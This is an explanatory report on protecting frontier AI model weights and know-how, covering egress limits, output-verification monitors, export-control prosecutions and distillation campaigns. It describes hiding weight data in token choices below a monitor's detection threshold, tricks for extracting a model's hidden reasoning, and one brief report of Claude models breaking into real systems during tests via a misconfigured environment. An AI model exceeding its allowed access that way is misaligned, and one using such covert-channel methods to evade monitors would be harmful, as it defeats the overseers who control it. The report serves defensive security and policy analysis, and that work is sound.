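Weights leaving a popular service are harder to notice because its normal traffic is so large. Suppose it sends customers a trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces), at about 4 bytes each. That is 4 terabytes of legitimate traffic a day, equal to four copies of the model. A limit high enough to allow this traffic would also let the whole file out in six hours, so a developer or inspector cannot tell from volume alone whether weights are leaving.

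The developer could subtract the answers it has logged from its total traffic and limit only the remainder. To get the remainder down to 1 gigabyte, it would have to account for all but one part in 4,000 of its traffic. Ordinary network overhead, such as address information and repeated transmissions, can easily exceed that.

Compression would let the developer limit outgoing data more tightly, because text usually compresses much better than weights do. If the service could shrink its answers to a tenth of their size, it would need to send only 0.4 terabytes a day, and at that rate the file would take at least two and a half days to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, which would send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the boundary. The weaker model would then write the full text for the customer.

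The SL5 draft largely avoids the problem because it mainly covers models that developers use internally for research, on a network with no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues assume the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and say developers need other controls if this assumption is wrong.

### Checking that an answer is genuine

Even if a developer can match every outgoing byte to an answer, someone who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers. Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to limit this by checking whether the model would have produced that text.

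For each position in an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software uses random numbers to choose one. Those numbers come from a formula with a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same token.

In the design, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample using a trusted copy of the model and its code. Security staff then investigate answers that differ too much from the expected ones.

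Some differences have an innocent cause. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the token at only about 2 per cent of positions.

The amount of data someone can hide in an answer depends on the positions where the verification server would accept more than one token. If it would accept k different tokens at a position, that position can carry at most log₂ k bits. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 positions with two acceptable tokens and one acceptable token everywhere else. Someone can hide at most 20 bits in it, although its text takes up about 32,000 bits.

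In practice the server has to accept more variation than this, or it would flag too many legitimate answers. Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, that reduction would raise the minimum time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200 days.

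The protection is weaker for a busier service. At the same 0.5 per cent, the service that sends 4 terabytes a day could leak up to 20 gigabytes a day, so the whole file could be copied out in 50 days. A real attacker would probably manage less than this worst case.

Checking an answer costs less than generating it, because the server already has the full text and can process every position at once. It also does not need to check everything. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one:

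1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 0.99

One suspicious answer is not enough to show that weights are leaving, because honest answers sometimes look suspicious too. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method put in its most suspicious category. The alarm went off on nearly every honest stream of answers and missed one kind of attack completely. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

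The new method combines evidence across answers, rather like a series of bets. Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain an unusual mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after each unusual answer, and multiplies it by 0.8 after each normal one. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 1:

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

If an attack makes 40 per cent of answers unusual, the score typically passes 200 after about 20 answers, and the monitor raises an alarm. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, no matter how long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the total risk of a false alarm at 1 per cent, allowing for errors in measuring the normal rate. This guarantee holds only if the traffic resembles the traffic used to measure the normal rate, so the developer may have to remeasure that rate after changing its software.

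In simulations with four open-weight models, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every stream from the simpler attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. But in streams of 250 answers, it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token from a better-informed attacker. At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing a trillion tokens a day would leak 3.75 gigabytes daily, or a terabyte in about 270 days. A real service would give the monitor far more than 250 answers, which would expose some of these leaks, but not any that are too small to stand out from normal variation.

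A delay of several months is still useful because staff may discover the intruder in other ways, and the thief may end up with an outdated model. The delay helps less if the main concern is misuse, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

Output checks also do little to protect small secrets. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so it can leak at a rate far too slow for extracting weights. Keys must therefore stay inside protected hardware even when output checks are very good.

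### What developers say they do

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and said its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested theft. It expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult. They were among more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

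In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype, running on its production service, that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company had also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one harmless fault.

According to *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of Anthropic's roadmap, the company wanted the prototype mainly to reveal whether an attacker had modified a model after training, so it may not detect theft. Rinberg and colleagues warn that some verification methods show only that a text is consistent with a model, not that the model's normal sampling process produced it. Such a check could confirm that the right model was running and still miss data hidden in the choice of tokens.

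Anthropic has also become more optimistic about isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had tested some of its work in prototype isolated environments and planned to move some systems that run models into such environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to the corresponding physical security, and that month it added new goals for its data centres.

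Other companies have helped to write the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and someone who used to hold that post at Google DeepMind. The draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in it, so their inclusion does not commit either company to adopting it.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Network exits that are supposed to be closed therefore need regular testing.

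In the other case, contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models for unassigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but the delay suggests that even a well-resourced company can overlook unauthorised access to its models.

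### What an inspector would need

A developer looks for thieves, but an outside inspector must also consider that the developer may have sent the weights abroad itself and changed the records to hide it. The inspector therefore cannot rely on the developer's logs alone.

An inspector would first need to know every route out of the network. Rinberg and colleagues assume that all communication passes through one gateway, so their limits on theft do not apply if there is another route. The inspector could compare the building's network plans with its actual cables and install a meter on each outgoing line. The meter would only need to count bytes, so it would reveal little about the model or its customers. If the meters recorded 5 terabytes and the developer's logs accounted for only 4, the developer would have to explain the other terabyte.

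The logs also have to be tamper-evident. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which is built from short digital fingerprints called hashes. The developer computes a hash of each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. Changing any record would change the final hash.

An inspector could collect that final hash every day. The hash is only about 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the records. The inspector would then choose which records to examine, and the developer could not rewrite them without being caught because it had already handed over the hash.

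However, a Merkle tree cannot show that a record was accurate or complete when the developer created it. The logging device would have to be one that the developer could not secretly alter, perhaps because both sides had inspected and sealed it. Comparing its records with the meters' readings would provide another check.

The inspector would need access to the weights to rerun the model's answers, but giving the inspector a copy would create another target for thieves. The check could instead run on an isolated machine at the developer's site. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a verification server send out almost nothing except its verdict. This is meant to stop thieves from using the server to steal the weights, but it would also protect the developer's trade secrets from the inspector. A hash of the weights could confirm that the machine was checking the same model that customers used.

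Both sides would have to trust that machine. The inspector would want proof that it ran the agreed test, and the developer would want proof that it did not copy anything else. Remote attestation could provide some of this proof if both sides trusted the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult when the inspector and the manufacturer come from rival countries.

Customers' privacy is another concern, since the logs contain their conversations. One of the 2025 paper's suggestions is to count suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and look more closely only when one user's count passes a set limit.

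Outsiders must currently rely largely on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. It shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. These reasons for secrecy are reasonable, but an inspector would need access to the missing details under a duty of confidentiality.

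A duty to report thefts would also help inspectors. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

### Insiders, physical copies and states

Some employees need powerful access to do their jobs, and a rule requiring two people to approve an action fails if the two collude. The SL5 draft sets out five levels of staff vetting, with interviews and intensive monitoring for those closest to the weights, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state, from the threats its security standard at the time had to cover.

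Network meters cannot detect a storage device that someone carries out of the building. The SL5 draft tries to prevent such removals with controlled entrances, escorts for visitors and a rule that at least two authorised people must be present. But it also requires developers to use encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the enclave's bandwidth limit. Some devices would therefore leave legitimately, and the developer or inspector would have to track each one and control its decryption key.

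The hardest case is a state that wants to hide a transfer from a foreign inspector. SL5 is meant to protect a company from hostile governments, and much of it depends on guards, managers and key holders who answer to that company. The company's own government may be able to order these people to cooperate, or take over the site by force. It could also refuse the inspector entry or keep a second copy of the weights at a site the inspector does not know about. Meters and logs at declared data centres would then be accurate but would not record the transfer.

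All these methods also work much better for weights than for know-how. A developer's valuable techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, so a limit on outgoing data does little to contain them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a successor to the 2024 report, identifies 44 ways to attack these techniques and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting them.

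## How have governments and UN panels found transfers of know-how?

After know-how leaves a company, investigators have to reconstruct the transfer from logs, emails, travel records and witnesses. In two of the best-documented recent cases, involving the software company Cadence and the Google engineer Linwei Ding, the transfers went on for at least a year before anyone stopped them, even though much of the evidence was in the companies' own files.

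### The tools

In 2006, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed two pages of guidance, *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls*. It recommends that governments check regularly on organisations that transfer controlled technology, train investigators, and monitor those they suspect. It also recommends that governments make exporters keep records of what they transferred, when, and to whom. The record-keeping recommendation covers only transfers "for which licenses have been issued", so it misses the exporters investigators most need to find, those who never applied for a licence. US rules are broader and require companies to keep export records for five years whether or not the export needed a licence.

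Licthe conditions create a second kind of evidence. If BIS approves a foreign engineer on the condition that she sees only certain specifications, an auditor can compare that condition with the log of files she opened. However, officials at other agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the removed conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

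If a transfer does not require a licence, an auditor has no licence conditions to check. In October 2022 BIS and other agencies exempted some deemed exports to Chinese nationals in the United States from licence requirements, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption covered technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking, which is some of the know-how most relevant to AI.

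Visa screening happens before the person has learned anything sensitive. The United Kingdom, for example, requires many foreign nationals to get a certificate before they start postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. Officials can reject an applicant because of a past employer or a proposed project, but they cannot foresee what a student will later learn from colleagues.

Governments also offer lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. This gives a company that discovers an honest mistake a reason to report it, but the incentive is weaker if the staff who know about a violation earn commission on the sales.

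The remaining sources are tips and intelligence. Prosecutors rarely publish how an intelligence agency learned of a transfer, so public case files probably understate how often agencies discover them.

### What the enforcement figures count

BIS has grown considerably. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, GAO found. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, it reported these results:

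| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Individuals and companies convicted | 65 |
| Administrative cases completed | 53 |
| Civil penalties | $108 million |
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Detentions of goods | 705 |
| Seizures | 232 |
| Checks on foreign buyers and users | 1,840 |

Many of these measures work best for goods. Officers made 1,786 of the 1,840 checks after shipment, when they can visit a customer and see whether a machine is still there. If the export was a file, an officer may be able to confirm that the customer has it, but not that nobody else has a copy. The convictions include cases about firearms, aircraft parts and drones, and at least one involved technical data. Yuksel Senbol received 15 months in prison for offences that included passing data related to US Air Force technology to a foreign national.

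Cadence's $95 million penalty made up nearly nine-tenths of the total, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. In calendar year 2024, before the Cadence settlement, BIS imposed $10 million in civil penalties. The increase is therefore weak evidence that BIS was finding more intangible transfers.

BIS also processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average. The Commerce Department's Inspector General had earlier checked 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. It found that none of the 76 approvals broke the rules, which is reassuring about the companies that applied.

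### Cadence and the military university

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes software for designing chips. One of its Chinese customers was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's top military body. In February 2015 BIS added NUDT to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US items, because it believed that the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

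According to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day, but staff at the Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the name of a front organisation, Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the front's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

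Cadence made at least 59 unlicensed exports by September 2020. Some were of equipment that employees installed on the university's campus. University staff also downloaded software and chip designs directly from Cadence's website. Because Cadence ran the website, it could have seen who was using the technology if its compliance staff had known who the customer really was.

Cadence ended its business with the front organisation in September 2020, citing the link to NUDT. A month later it agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip company closely tied to the university, and it continued sending technology to Phytium until February 2021, when an internal review led it to stop. Cadence did not report the violations voluntarily, and the Justice Department does not say what first alerted investigators.

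Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025, more than ten years after the first violations. The criminal and civil penalties totalled more than $140 million after each agency credited payments made to the other. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the recipients develop supercomputers for China's military modernisation and nuclear weapons programmes. Penalties cannot recover the chip designs or what the university's engineers learned from five years of using the tools.

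The emails helped prosecutors prove the case by showing what employees knew. They did much less to prevent the sales, because the people who wrote them were hiding the customer from the compliance staff who might have read them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google had much stronger monitoring than most employers, but it missed the main theft by one of its engineers for 19 months. The engineer, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged file transfers, compared employees' login locations with their badge records, and limited network access from China.

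Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over a year, starting in May 2022. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he seemed to be at work.

Google detected a separate, smaller upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all the copies. He didn't mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

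On 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home or belongings on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and his online accounts a week later.

Google's logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody recognised their significance until the news from Beijing prompted investigators to look further back. Automated monitoring produced one alert, which Ding explained away. This suggests that a developer that finds an employee has copied something improperly should search that person's whole history before accepting an explanation.

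The stolen material was know-how about building the machines that train models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists information on Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but does not mention model weights. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*.

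A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found no sign that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, or that his colleagues in China worked for it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

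On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding appealed. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

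Prosecutors charged Ding with trade-secret theft and espionage, so they did not need to prove an unlicensed export. Trade-secret law can cover an employee with authorized access to the information, and it applies before the files leave the country. But it only helps when the owner wants to keep the secret. If a laboratory's management decided to share its training methods with a foreign partner, there would be no theft to prosecute, and the government would have to rely on export law.

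Sentences in such cases vary widely. The US Department of Justice announced that Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, was sentenced to 46 months in prison after admitting that he stole trade secrets. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, and the stolen technologies included ways to detect nuclear missile launches.

### A deemed-export settlement

Cases about foreign employees doing their ordinary jobs usually involve much smaller sums. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian company that makes equipment for producing hard disks, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle with BIS. BIS alleged that the company had released controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence, and had continued to do so after noticing the problem and applying for one. Intevac had disclosed the matter itself.

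Self-reporting matters more for deemed exports than for most other violations because they may leave no trace outside the company. Only someone who knows an employee's nationality, the classification of the drawings and whether he had access to them can tell that the company has broken the law, and that person is usually a colleague.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026, though two leaks of less closely guarded models had. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model resembling one of the French company Mistral's private models appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older model.

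Both cases came to light because someone posted the files publicly. A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep them secret, run them on isolated machines, and perhaps use them only to speed up its own research. The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened.

The same difficulty affects any estimate of how common illegal transfers of know-how are. Google caught Ding after he advertised his experience to investors. An engineer who took the same files and quietly joined an established Chinese laboratory might never have been caught. If investigators know of ten cases, the true number could be twelve or several hundred. The known cases do show how transfers are discovered, most often through an informed insider, a public boast or a careless second attempt.

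### Sanctions on teaching North Korea

Most export controls begin with a controlled item, but the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea also restrict what North Koreans may be taught. Resolution 1718 of 2006 prohibited technical training, advice and assistance related to banned weapons and equipment. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 required all states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in fields that could help the country's nuclear or missile programmes, including advanced physics, aerospace engineering and advanced computer simulation.

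In November 2016, Resolution 2321 added more subjects and suspended scientific and technical cooperation with people officially sponsored by or representing North Korea. Medical exchanges are exempt. Cooperation in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing needs approval from the Council's sanctions committee. In other fields, a government can allow a project if it decides the work will not help the weapons programmes and notifies the committee in advance.

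These rules can apply to knowledge found in any university library, including material taught in the catalogue courses that US export law does not control. The Council's approach makes more sense for a country as isolated as North Korea, where a good teacher may be harder to find than a textbook. The same approach would be almost impossible to apply to machine learning in general, because so many people teach it and so much of the material is online.

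### What the Panel of Experts could find

The Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to investigate violations. Its members, eight in later years, wrote to governments, companies and universities, examined evidence that states chose to share, and searched public sources. They could not search buildings or compel anyone to testify.

Academic exchanges suited this method because academics publish. In its 2016 report, the panel described a UN-affiliated centre in India that had trained North Koreans in space science, including someone who later worked for North Korea's space agency. The panel also looked for papers that North Korean scientists had written with foreign co-authors. Such a paper is good evidence that its authors worked together and of what they studied. It reveals little about unpublished data they may have exchanged, and a team that wanted to hide its work could leave the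 North Korean scientist's name off the paper.

According to Banerjee, a 2024 SIPRI report also found that North Korea, Iran and above all China had exploited academic relations to obtain missile technology.

The panel also reported on North Koreans abroad who use false identities to get remote programming jobs, with much of their pay going to the state. Its last major report, in March 2024, cited one government's estimate that more than 3,000 IT workers were abroad and about 1,000 were inside North Korea, together earning $250 million to $600 million a year. The wide range shows that the estimate was uncertain, and outsiders could not check the intelligence behind it.

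These jobs are mainly a way to earn money, but they can also give the worker access to an employer's technology. US prosecutors alleged in June 2025 that one such scheme had gained access to the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained technical data controlled under the US arms rules. The company thought it was dealing with someone in the United States because the worker controlled a laptop that an accomplice kept in an American home. The FBI searched 29 suspected "laptop farms" of this kind in 16 states. Although the work and the data moved entirely over the internet, the laptops gave investigators physical evidence to find.

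### After the panel

Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for renewal, and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, but the sanctions and the committee that oversees them remain in force.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, published in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and IT workers, and identified such workers in at least eight countries, including China, Russia and Laos.

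The new team has some practical advantages over the UN panel. Its members already agree that the sanctions should be enforced, and neither Russia nor China can block its reports, whereas the panel included experts from both countries. But the team has no mandate from the Security Council, so it lacks comparable authority to request information. When the panel asked a Chinese university about a joint paper with a North Korean scientist, the resolutions at least urged China to cooperate, although the university's answer was unhelpful.

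## Can a model's capabilities spread without an unauthorised transfer of its weights?

A company can keep its weights secure and still lose much of the advantage they give it. A competitor can train a model on the outputs the company sells to customers, or another developer can publish a model that is nearly as good. Controls on closed weights, such as the former ECCN 4E091, do not prevent either.

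### How answers become training data

In distillation, a developer uses one model, the teacher, to produce training examples for another, the student. It collects questions, sends them to the teacher, throws out the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

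where p is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, based on the question and the tokens before it. The error falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and built a training set of 10,750 examples in two languages. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method suits companies short of computing power, because they pay for a difficult answer once and can keep using it.

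A teacher model's reasoning is more useful for training a student model than its final answers, because the reasoning shows how to work through a problem. Providers usually hide the full reasoning, so distillers try to extract it. They may ask the teacher model to correct a chain of reasoning or explain how it would grade one, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

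The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it learns only what the collected answers show. Ten thousand answers about programming may do little to improve its chemistry. It also learns less from each answer than it could if a company were distilling its own model, because the company can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, while an outsider normally sees only the token the model chose. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

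Distillation mostly fails to transfer safety training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model can gain strong coding ability while acquiring little of the teacher model's safety behaviour. The distiller has no reason to collect refusals and can delete any that appear in the teacher's outputs.

### Spotting a distiller among the customers

The methods in the previous sections for catching stolen weights do not detect distillation, because a distiller collects answers that the provider meant to send. To detect it, providers have to look at who is asking and what they ask for.

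Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the signs of such an attack. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent with synchronised timing from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods, suggest that someone is building a training set, although any one of the requests would look harmless. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns, including attempts to extract reasoning. To work out who is behind a campaign, it compares network addresses and request metadata, and exchanges information with other companies.

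Distillers spread their requests across many accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Across the campaigns it reported in February 2026, about 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. A legitimate business could make more than that in a day, so a limit on each account would not have caught the distillers.

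Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Questions from real customers are varied and natural, so they should be much harder to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic also says the practice exposed sensitive military and government data.

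US security agencies have advised providers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning. A distiller who knew about the change could switch accounts. But a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that legitimate heavy users now have reason to wonder whether they are getting the full product.

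### The accusations of 2026

Suspicions of distillation go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported distillation attempts. In a second report that September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The largest campaign Anthropic attributed to a single company was about nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined.

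| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | February |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning | September |

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies wrote that the Chinese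 government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government ran them.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and that the company's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Yet most of the American models they listed, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024. Those models could have contributed to later versions, but only some of the older GPT-4 models could have contributed to the version that the $5.6 million figure describes.

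Timing is also the main difficulty with the charge against Moonshot. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on sale for about three days in June and fifteen in July. Several AI researchers doubted that this was long enough to distil the model on the alleged scale, as CNN reported and ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* recounts. A Moonshot executive credited K3's progress to the company's own architecture, and the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

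Eighteen days would be enough to collect a useful set of examples for the last stages of training. Anthropic says MiniMax, for example, once moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But eighteen days is far too short to account for all of K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so most of its ability must have come from other sources, possibly including earlier American models. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 of them.

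Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's numbers because Anthropic holds the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The Chinese research papers in the Reuters review are better evidence that the practice is common, since they describe it openly, but they do not show that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Distillation is indeed standard, and American companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The American complaint is about the use of false accounts, the breach of terms of use and the scale of the distillation.

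An official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges a laboratory collected does not show how much its model improved. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the two versions. Only the laboratories could run this test, and they have little reason to publish the results.

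In a memo of 23 April, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that distilled abilities may not hold up as providers get better at stopping distillation. If Chinese progress slowed after American companies blocked it, that would support Washington's view. But the United States has been tightening chip controls at the same time. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model may slip into 2027 and that Moonshot may take twice as long between major releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their rules on using outputs, so either change could explain a slowdown.

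### The law on distillation

Distillation is not illegal in itself. A provider's first resort is its contract with the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and can close the account of anyone who breaks the rule. Suing a laboratory is harder if it bought access through a reseller and never agreed to the terms itself.

Intellectual property law does not fit distillation well. US copyright requires a human author, so a provider probably cannot claim copyright in most of its model's answers. Trade-secret law allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A provider would therefore have a better case against a laboratory that used false identities than against one that bought the same answers under its own name. Where distillers use stolen credit cards or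 access keys, as Anthropic alleges, ordinary fraud and computer-crime laws apply.

Export law currently does little to control the questions and answers used in distillation. As the June directive showed, it is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List. A listing would mainly stop a laboratory from receiving chips and other items subject to the EAR, and might not make its further queries unlawful. Sanctions could go further by barring Americans from doing business with the laboratory, but its staff could still buy access under another name. The Remote Access Security Act, if the Senate passed it, might give BIS a firmer basis for regulating access directly.

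For now, the government's main proposal is for model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share information about suspicious accounts, since none of them sees a whole campaign. SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

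### Once the weights are public

Developers can also release the weights of a distilled model publicly. If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of Fable 5's capabilities are now in a model that anyone can download, and closing Moonshot's accounts would not undo that.

US rules and China's draft both exempt weights that are already public, but a developer can still attach conditions to their use. For example, Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large companies that resell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot would have to find and sue any company that ignored this requirement, and it cannot switch off that company's copy.

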